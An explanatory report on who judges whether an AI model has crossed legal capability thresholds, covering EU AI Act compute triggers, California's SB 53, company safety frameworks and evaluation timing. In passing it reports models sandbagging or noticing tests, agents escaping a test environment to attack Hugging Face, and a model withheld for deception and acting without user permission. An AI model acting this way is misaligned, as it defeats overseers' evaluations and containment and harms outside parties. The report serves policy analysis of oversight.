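# Who decides that an AI model has crossed a legal capability threshold

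## What a capability trigger is and who might judge it

A capability trigger is a level of artificial-intelligence (AI) capability, or a measurable stand-in for it, at which a rule imposes new duties on a model's developer. The European Union's AI Act and a 2025 California statute each contain one, and the largest AI companies have written their own into safety policies since 2023. Lawmakers and companies use triggers to spare ordinary models the rules meant for the few that could help someone build a weapon or break into critical computer systems. Someone must then establish whether a particular model has crossed the trigger, and that formal finding is called a determination.

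The simplest capability trigger is an if-then commitment. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes it as a rule that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer must wait if they are not ready. In the primer's example of biological and chemical weapons, the "tripwire" is the ability to coach a malicious person interactively until that person has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer of a model that can do this may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such coaching from it, and must store its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can.

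Much of the appeal of such a commitment is that people who disagree about whether AI is anywhere near this level can still sign it, since it requires nothing of them until the condition is met. Companies can adopt these commitments voluntarily and regulators can enforce them, but either way they take effect only once someone decides that the condition has been met.

### Four jobs and four candidates

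The weapons example contains four jobs that are easy to confuse: setting the threshold, producing the evidence, making the determination and choosing the consequence.

Whoever sets the threshold decides how much a model must help, how unskilled the person it helps may be, how likely that person must be to succeed, and how large the harm must be. These are partly value judgements. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that other industries answer such questions with numbers. They cite American aviation rules, which cap the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight at one in a billion per flight-hour, and British nuclear regulators, who treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable. For AI, they propose choosing an acceptable level of risk, mapping how capabilities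 could lead to harm, and setting the threshold at the capability where the risk would exceed that level. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to choose the acceptable risk. They also concede that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision.

Companies have mostly set their own thresholds and defined them in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's policy distinguishes "High" capabilities, which significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, from "Critical" ones, which open a new route without ready precedent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI approves the risk models behind these definitions internally, without third-party validation.

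The evidence comes from testing the model. A test result shows how the model performed under certain conditions, whereas a determination is a judgement, sometimes with legal effect, about what that result means. A laboratory that can run the test well may have no authority to make the determination, and a ministry with that authority may have no one who can run the test. Choosing the consequence of a determination is a separate task. If a finding that a model has crossed the threshold automatically stops the release of an expensive product, the body responsible has a reason to interpret doubtful evidence as showing that it has not. Koessler and colleagues raise a similar worry that fixed risk limits could tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates.

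Four kinds of decision-maker could judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The developer can judge its own model, as it does under company policies and, in large part, under California's statute, SB 53. A regulator can designate a model or a company, which is a binding decision that places it in a regulated class. An outside body can judge, either as an evaluator that tests the model or as an accredited certifier whose finding has legal effect. A panel of scientists can raise the alarm. The EU's scientific panel does this by sending a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a model, to the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models.

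### Training compute as a proxy

The kind of trigger determines what the decider has to establish. Some triggers use an easily measured proxy for capability, usually training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Others require a direct finding about what the model can do.

EU law uses both a capability test and a compute threshold. According to the AI Act text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model counts as a "model with systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable models, if technical tools show that it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, but developers may contest this with evidence of what the model can do, according to Technology's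 Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform about 312 trillion operations a second, or roughly 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, it would take about a thousand of these chips running continuously for a year to reach the EU threshold, and about ten thousand to reach California's.

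Their case for compute rests mostly on practicality. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts and calculate it cheaply afterwards. The company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing trade secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares small firms. The figure also gives some indication of danger. In experiments across many model sizes, prediction errors fall in a regular way as training runs grow, and models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, including in ways that criminals could use.

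Even so, training compute is only loosely linked to capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. This was possible because training methods had changed. Most language models used to need about a hundred times more compute for pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large amount of data, than for the later tuning known as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found post-training methods for "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and these methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20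 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match the performance that had previously taken $200 million and $2 million.

Epoch AI calls these figures rough, and it expected OpenAI's next flagship to return to larger training runs. The estimate also does not establish which side of any legal line the two models fall on, but it shows that anyone judging capability by compute alone would have ranked them in the wrong order.

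Counting compute is also difficult. In May 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because later tuning usually added about 1% to the total. Newer methods have since weakened that argument, and the preamble to the EU Act and the California statute both count later tuning. Epoch AI also asks whether a large model's compute counts towards a smaller model's total if the large model generates the smaller one's training data. Neither approach settles this.

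Legal thresholds can also miss capability gained after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU threshold, a revoked American executive order and the emerging British code of practice, and finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference, the computing a model does when people use it. Yet a developer can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer, by sampling many answers and keeping the best, or by building it into an agent with tools and memory. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in one that makes up the difference during inference. The second model would fall below both the European and the Californian thresholds. Ansari reports no measurements behind these illustrative figures, but developers of reasoning models now rely on extra inference to improve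 capability.

A compute line therefore misses some dangerous models and flags some harmless ones. Lowering the line reduces the misses but adds false alarms. Heim and Koessler accept this tradeoff and would use compute only as an initial filter. Crossing the line would bring a model to a regulator's notice and oblige the developer to test it, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needs. Ansari also keeps compute as a pre-screen. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would instead attach the duties to the company, for instance once its yearly spending on AI research passes a set amount. Their trigger would stay useful longer because it does not depend on how developers happen to build models in a given year. However, it only settles which companies deserve oversight, so somebody would still have to judge whether a given model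 can coach a novice through making a weapon.

### How a capability evaluation works

Direct findings come closer to that question, but the law's wording complicates them. The EU Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. That standard is relative to other models, while the weapons tripwire is a fixed level of ability, so a model could lead the field and still be unable to help with a weapon. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits, raises the possibility that a specialised model could trail the field and still be dangerous, though its own definition of the frontier is also relative (no more than a year behind the best on broad tests).

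An evaluation for the weapons tripwire would run roughly as follows. Testers start from a threat model, an account of who would do the harm and where that person would need help. They turn this into tasks, which may be exam-style questions on laboratory technique, open-ended attempts by specialists (a "red team") to draw out dangerous assistance, or an uplift study, which measures how much further people get with the model than without it. They then try to bring out the most the model can do, a step called elicitation, by using better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and sometimes deliberate retraining for harm. They score the results against a success criterion and argue what the score implies about the real world. Choices at each step can change the answer, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) calls for evaluation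 reports to document the system version, the tasks, the elicitation procedure, the success criteria and the assumptions that connect behaviour with risk.

Weak elicitation causes tests to miss capabilities that a model has. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has observed that models which fail a bare test often succeed once testers supply tools and better prompting. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, concludes from this that a claim about capability is really a claim about one test configuration if it doesn't say how the capability was elicited.

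Tests may also miss a capability because of "sandbagging", in which a model that detects a test performs below its true ability. When Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo concluded the evaluations could not give reliable evidence of its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what people intend. That finding concerns the model's behaviour, and extending it to hidden abilities is an inference. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an open statement by OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe no one is watching.

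Even the format of a test changes the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, such as multiple choice and open-ended answers, and that results from one format alone could not predict the size of the gap. The gap also went in different directions for safety and capability. A threshold set as a score on one test could therefore flag a model that would not be flagged if the same questions were asked in another format.

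Test suites also become less useful as models improve. A benchmark, a standard set of scored tasks, is saturated once many models score near the top. It can then no longer distinguish a somewhat capable model from a far more capable one, so a decider who relies on it will either flag nearly every new model or have no basis for a decision.

Tests can also overstate or miss the harm a model could actually cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says that benchmark performance often seems to overstate practical usefulness because tests leave out the complexity of real work. A model might answer every written question about a pathogen while the person asking still lacks materials and practical skills, so a false alarm is likely, although the report says it is hard to assess how far material barriers still hold such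 people back. The same tests also fail to capture risks in new domains and novel tasks, so a dangerous capability can go undetected.

Passing a capability test is generally stronger evidence than failing one. A model that completes a task has shown that it can do that task, though this may not show that it could help with weapons. A model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability, and the 2026 edition still describes the evaluation field as immature. A decider who must prove that a model has not crossed a threshold therefore has a harder task than one who must prove that it has.

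### Five yardsticks

Every decider faces these problems, so it is useful to compare how each one handles them, using five criteria: access to information, conflict of interest, speed, fairness to the developer, and handling of uncertainty.

Whoever judges a model needs to know how it was tested, because a score means little without the set-up that produced it. The developer has by far the most access, since it holds the weights, the unreleased versions and the test logs, and it has commercial reasons to keep them private. It also has the strongest conflict of interest, since it bears the consequences of an adverse finding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

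Speed matters for two reasons. A policy head at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. And a late determination can be worthless if the developer has published the weights, because nobody can recall them. Fairness to the developer is a reason to go slower. A false alarm may hold up a system that cost billions of dollars, so a developer can reasonably expect to know the standard in advance, see the evidence and respond to it. A compute threshold gives better advance notice of the standard than any test does.

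The other criteria depend on how a decider handles uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may impose useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. A decider can treat a model as below the threshold until someone proves otherwise, or as above it until someone rules out the danger. In 2025, several developers took the second, more cautious approach and released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

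## When in a model's life the judgement is made

A large model takes months to build, and as evidence about it accumulates, the chances to prevent harm run out. Before training, the developer can still cancel the run but has no model to test. By the time many users have shown what a released model can do, the developer may no longer be able to withdraw it. Company policies have long spread the judgement across this period. According to an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, developers typically planned evaluations during training, before deployment and after it.

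### Planning a training run

At the planning stage, a developer knows how many chips it will use and for how long, and it can forecast test scores by extrapolating from smaller models. The model doesn't exist yet, so the developer cannot observe its capabilities, but any harm, including theft of the weights, can still be prevented.

The EU's compute threshold can be applied before training starts. Under the European Commission's *Article 52* text, a developer must notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so they can tell how much compute a run will use. The Commission asks them to estimate the total before the large pre-training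 run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they should notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, they should keep tracking actual and expected compute for the rest of the model's life.

The notification is brief. It gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and describes the estimation method. One accepted method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice.

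Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. It then uses another 3 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The Commission treats everything a developer does to its model after the start of pre-training as part of one lifecycle, so the two amounts are added together. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

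When the duty to notify arises depends on what the developer planned. If it intended the reinforcement learning from the outset, its first estimate is already 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the two weeks run from that estimate, before any training. If it adds the reinforcement learning to its plans after pre-training, the two weeks start once it can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold, which will usually be when it allocates the chips. A developer that does not foresee the crossing, perhaps because it keeps extending a short run, has two weeks from when it happens. The model crosses the threshold when the reinforcement learning has used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, two-thirds of its eventual total.

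The last case leaves little time to act. The guidelines list a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100 chip, and their sample calculations assume that developers achieve half of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips would finish the pre-training in about 19 days and the reinforcement learning in seven. The model would cross the threshold on the fifth day of reinforcement learning, and a developer that took the full two weeks to notify the Commission would do so more than eleven days after training ended. The words "without delay" count against waiting that long, but the regulator can reliably get notice during training only if the developer makes an early estimate.

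Notification and regulation also start at different times. On the Commission's reading, the duties to assess and reduce risk apply as soon as the model meets the condition, so a developer that planned everything from the outset would notify before training and take on those duties during the reinforcement learning. The developer may argue in its notification that the model does not belong in the class, but this does not suspend the duties.

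The estimate is less precise than these dates imply. The Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30%, so a reported 8 × 10^24 could mean a true figure of 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The total also depends on which compute counts. Developers must include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples they discard, but not the compute used for safety testing, failed experiments or training auxiliary models. If half of the reinforcement learning compute in the example went on training a separate "reward model" to score the main model's attempts, the countable total would fall to 9.5 × 10^24 and the developer would not have to notify the Commission. The guidelines also settle, for EU purposes, Epoch AI's question about large models that teach small ones. The compute that generates private training data counts, but the compute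 that trained the larger model does not.

A developer that misses the deadline risks a fine, and the Commission may itself designate the model. The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

### During training

During training, the developer can test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. A low score is weak evidence that the finished model will lack a capability, since later tuning may bring out abilities the test missed. But the developer can still stop the run, improve security before the weights become worth stealing, or restrict what the model can access.

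The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) covers this period in the EU. It is a voluntary code, drafted by independent experts, that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they choose and justify in advance. These points may depend on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, the model's access to tools, or which users have access to it. A worrying result can lead to a full assessment.

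OpenAI's first safety framework used a single rule for when to test. According to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*, it called for dangerous-capability tests at least every time effective training compute doubled. Another commentary, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's preparedness framework*, approved of the short interval because in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, had emerged fully within a fivefold increase in compute, so a change in risk could plausibly appear within a threefold increase or less. Even a doubling rule can miss a great deal now that reinforcement learning adds so much capability for the compute it uses. In the worked example, compute rises by less than 40% after pre-training, so the rule would require no new test during reinforcement learning unless the company counted that training as a larger increase in effective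 compute than the raw figure.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a stricter condition in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. OpenAI would use them earlier, to judge whether it is safe to continue training.

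*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, describes more of the procedure. A colleague outside the training team writes a dissent, the team answers it, and senior leaders then review the case, each with a veto. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. However, the reviewers are OpenAI's own executives, and the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning. They leave out pre-training, which uses nearly three-quarters of the compute for the model in the example.

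OpenAI has since opened part of this stage to outsiders. thezvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements in November 2026 with four outside assessors, who will see checkpoints and look first at models during training and internal use. thezvi objects that this falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

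Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Developers can track perplexity throughout training. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It might therefore miss much of what reinforcement learning adds. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

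### Before internal use

Developers use models internally before they sell them. At this stage they can test a nearly finished model, watch it do practical tasks, and still keep it from the public. The rules for this stage are patchy. California's SB 53 provides for reports on the risks of internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and EU law, covers released models and, only "in some cases", internal models that might get around human oversight. The EU Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so it is doubtful that the Act covers a model that a company never intends to sell.

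A model can hurt the public before the public can use it, which weakens the common and plausible view that release is the right moment for judgement. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A determination made just before release, or even just before staff started using the model, would have come too late, because the attack happened while the developer was still gathering the kind of evidence on which a determination depends.

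A developer that tests for dangerous abilities therefore has to judge, before the test, at least how securely to contain the model. The incident does not show that a formal finding would have prevented the attack. A finding helps only if it leads to stronger containment, and the agents' conduct mattered as well as their ability. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two employees had emailed executives months earlier to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and that the company set their concerns aside to meet release deadlines. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

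OpenAI has since reorganised its decisions around three stages of a model's life (research, internal deployment and external deployment), and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company also concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access and should not rely on isolation alone to contain them. Those measures apply from the research stage, before either review.

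For the weapons threshold, most of the danger still begins at release, because the worry is that the model will help a malicious outsider. But the weights can be stolen, or the model can cause harm through its own actions, long before release, so a single date for judging all these risks will be wrong for some of them.

### Before release

The evidence is most complete just before release, when testers can examine the finished model with its safeguards switched on and off. The developer can still withhold the product or restrict who gets it. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and carried out tasks without asking users for permission. OpenAI hoped to reuse the underlying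 model for further reinforcement learning, so the late finding did not waste the whole investment. These were problems with the model's behaviour that could not have been detected from a compute figure.

The EU Code places its most demanding assessment at this point. Signatories identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, add safeguards and start again. They must then explain their reasoning in a Model Report to the AI Office. The full schedule runs from the notification to well after release:

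| When | What the signatory does |
|---|---|
| Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market | Confirms its safety framework, which sets out its risk levels and test points; the AI Office gets it within five business days |
| At chosen trigger points throughout the model's life | Runs lighter-touch evaluations |
| Before the model goes on the market | Completes a full risk assessment |
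| By the time the model goes on the market | Gives the AI Office the Model Report |
| Before it releases a deliberate change that materially undermines the earlier safety reasoning | Repeats the full assessment and updates the report |
| Within a reasonable time of learning of any other reason to doubt that reasoning | Does the same, then sends the update within five business days of confirming it |
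| Every six months, for its most capable models on the market | Sends an updated report, with some exceptions |
| Every 12 months after the model goes on the market, or sooner if there is reason for doubt | Reviews the framework itself |
| Two to 15 days after learning that the model was involved in a serious incident | Sends a first incident report |

The AI Office does not have to approve a model before release under this schedule, so the developer makes the decision at release and the regulator checks it afterwards. The AI Office may receive the Model Report on the day the model goes on sale. If it accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a short interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

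### The case against judging early

One objection to judging a model before or during training is that the evidence is weak. A forecast of capability from compute is a guess, as the case of GPT-5 showed, and a checkpoint may score low only because its training is unfinished. Judging early might therefore stop useful research because of a danger that is only projected, or give false reassurance that a model is safe.

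The other part is cost. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment. Meeting the higher security standards took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and research delays. Monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covered. According to InfoCom, OpenAI also complains that it put itself at a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories were holding themselves to comparable standards.

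These accounts of the burden come from the company itself and describe emergency repairs to a system that had just failed. Routine early checks could take much less work. An EU notification consists of a number and an explanation, and the Code exempts its lighter-touch tests from the technical standards that apply to the full assessment. Signatories don't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still hold. The complaint about competition is an argument for common rules, which OpenAI itself now proposes.

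The lack of evidence is a harder objection to answer. Early forecasts should therefore not carry heavy consequences, but a regulator still has reason to act on them, because the training run may be over and the weights may need protecting by the time better evidence arrives. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi welcomed OpenAI's use of one threshold for deployment and another for further training. By the same logic, a regulator could ask for notice based on a compute estimate, ask for stricter containment based on a checkpoint test, and ban release only on evidence from the finished model.

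### After release, and why a finding expires

A finding describes a model, a set of tools and a level of testing skill on a particular date. The developer can change the model or its tools by training the model further, connecting it to new software or letting it reason for longer. Testing skill improves without the developer doing anything, as users and researchers find better ways to get results. Writing about OpenAI's first framework, thezvi argued that no team of testers can draw out everything that internet users will after deployment, so thresholds have to allow for what others will find.

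The Code requires a safety margin, which must account for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. Suppose that 50 correct answers out of 100 would indicate danger and that a developer acts at 40. A model that scores 38 passes. If a new prompting method adds five points, the model scores 43, which is above the developer's action line but still below the danger level. If the method adds 15, the model scores 53 and the old finding is wrong, even though the weights haven't changed. A margin can cover small gains between tests, but developers still need to retest.

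When the threshold is fixed, only findings that a model is below it go out of date in this way. A model that could coach a novice through making a weapon last year can still do so. Under the EU's relative test, a finding that a model is above the threshold can also go out of date, because the Commission expects the level of the "most advanced models" to rise. A developer may ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons. A developer whose model the Commission has agreed to leave out of the class must notify it again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

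A fixed testing interval is easy to enforce because the next test falls due whether or not anyone admits a problem. But a six-month interval could span several models, since OpenAI was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for release less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. Fixed intervals also waste effort on retesting models that have not changed.

Re-testing after an event concentrates effort where the risk has changed. The Code's examples of such events include further training, new tools, more inference compute, serious incidents or near misses, and better evaluation methods. Under OpenAI's similar proposal for training, a newly found vulnerability that undermines a safety case would trigger a plan to pause every affected run. The weakness is that somebody has to notice the event and be willing to act on it. Under the Code, that is normally the developer, which must update its report when it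 has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its own justification has failed.

The Code uses both fixed intervals and triggering events, but the fixed interval has gaps. The six-month update applies only to a signatory's most capable models on the market, so it can miss an older model that many people still use. A signatory may also skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed since the last report. A developer could claim this exception even after a new prompting technique has revealed hidden abilities in a model, because its weights and tools are the same. The event-based rule should catch this case if the developer accepts that the technique matters. Mandatory re-testing on a fixed schedule with current elicitation methods, even when the developer considers its model unchanged, would close this gap, though some of the tests would be redundant.

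## When the developer judges its own model

Company policies, and the American state laws that now build on them, let the company that made a model judge whether it has crossed a threshold. METR counted nine companies whose safety policies set capability thresholds in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. At these three, employees run most of the tests and executives decide what the results mean. Outside experts may advise the executives but cannot vote on the decision.

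### Who decides inside the company

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, staff begin with automated tests. They set a score in advance, called the "indicative threshold", at which a model may have reached the danger level. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals, and they run it at its highest settings with the best available tools.

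Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper evidence, such as a laboratory study. The group is not bound by the scores and makes a "holistic judgment" that also weighs how sound the tests were. If it finds that the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group recommends whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model.

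OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the members of his advisory group for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without it. Only the board can overrule him, through a Safety and Security Committee that can demand reports and reverse decisions. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that this committee would become an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each area and its reasons for releasing the model, but it may redact them.

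It is harder to tell how closely the company follows this procedure. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote only that the advisory group "may" review its determinations. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that in July the company had disbanded the team responsible for this work. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff wrote a capability report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of the policy, decided whether it showed that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 relies on Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its safety plans. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported that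 under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels" and sets lower alert thresholds on its tests, so that work on safeguards can begin before a model becomes dangerous. Under the 2025 version, internal Google councils approve the response. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google applied the framework to Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. Google reported that the model had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. It thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, and accelerated its work on safeguards.

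### What the companies have found

Since 2025, at least one developer has found against its own model, despite the fear that no company would. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against theft of the weights and against "jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. It did so because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model crossed the relevant weapons threshold, though it had not established that the model did.

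OpenAI did the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. It rated the system High for biological and chemical capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported a similar warning about hacking in December, and in February 2026 OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity, again as a precaution. OpenAI has since written the practice into its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule out that it has.

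In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Yet according to the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its test results, Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true, because a model may make a skilled team faster without enabling it to build something new. But Anthropic itself defined how much help counts as crossing the threshold.

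GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, the company's highest level. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's makers, across many well-protected systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

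On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on evaluations from the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence for a positive finding, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes that evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. On this test, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In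 separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

In the same announcement, OpenAI also judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and its *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch two days later. The evidence for this second judgement is harder to assess. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring help protect against the rest, and OpenAI initially limited the most advanced functions to a small group of testers. But the company had not published a figure that would count as sufficient.

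OpenAI's framework also had no standard for this situation. The April 2025 text requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but its detailed examples cover only the High level. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, eleven days after the first Astra finding, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision as future work.

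Besides pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks, OpenAI kept its largest run on hold until 28 August and many Astra workloads paused until they met the new controls. It continued some Astra training and evaluation under those controls. Whether this satisfied the rule to halt depends on whether security measures announced in blog posts amount to a specified Critical standard. Only OpenAI has the authority to interpret its framework, so in effect it set that standard when it already had a model that needed to meet it.

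OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model that it released to selected customers in November 2026. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

These ratings show that companies will make adverse findings, at least when the result is more safeguards and a narrower or later release. They are weaker evidence of what a company would do if a finding meant abandoning a product, because Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra all reached customers.

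### Laws that hold a developer to its own text

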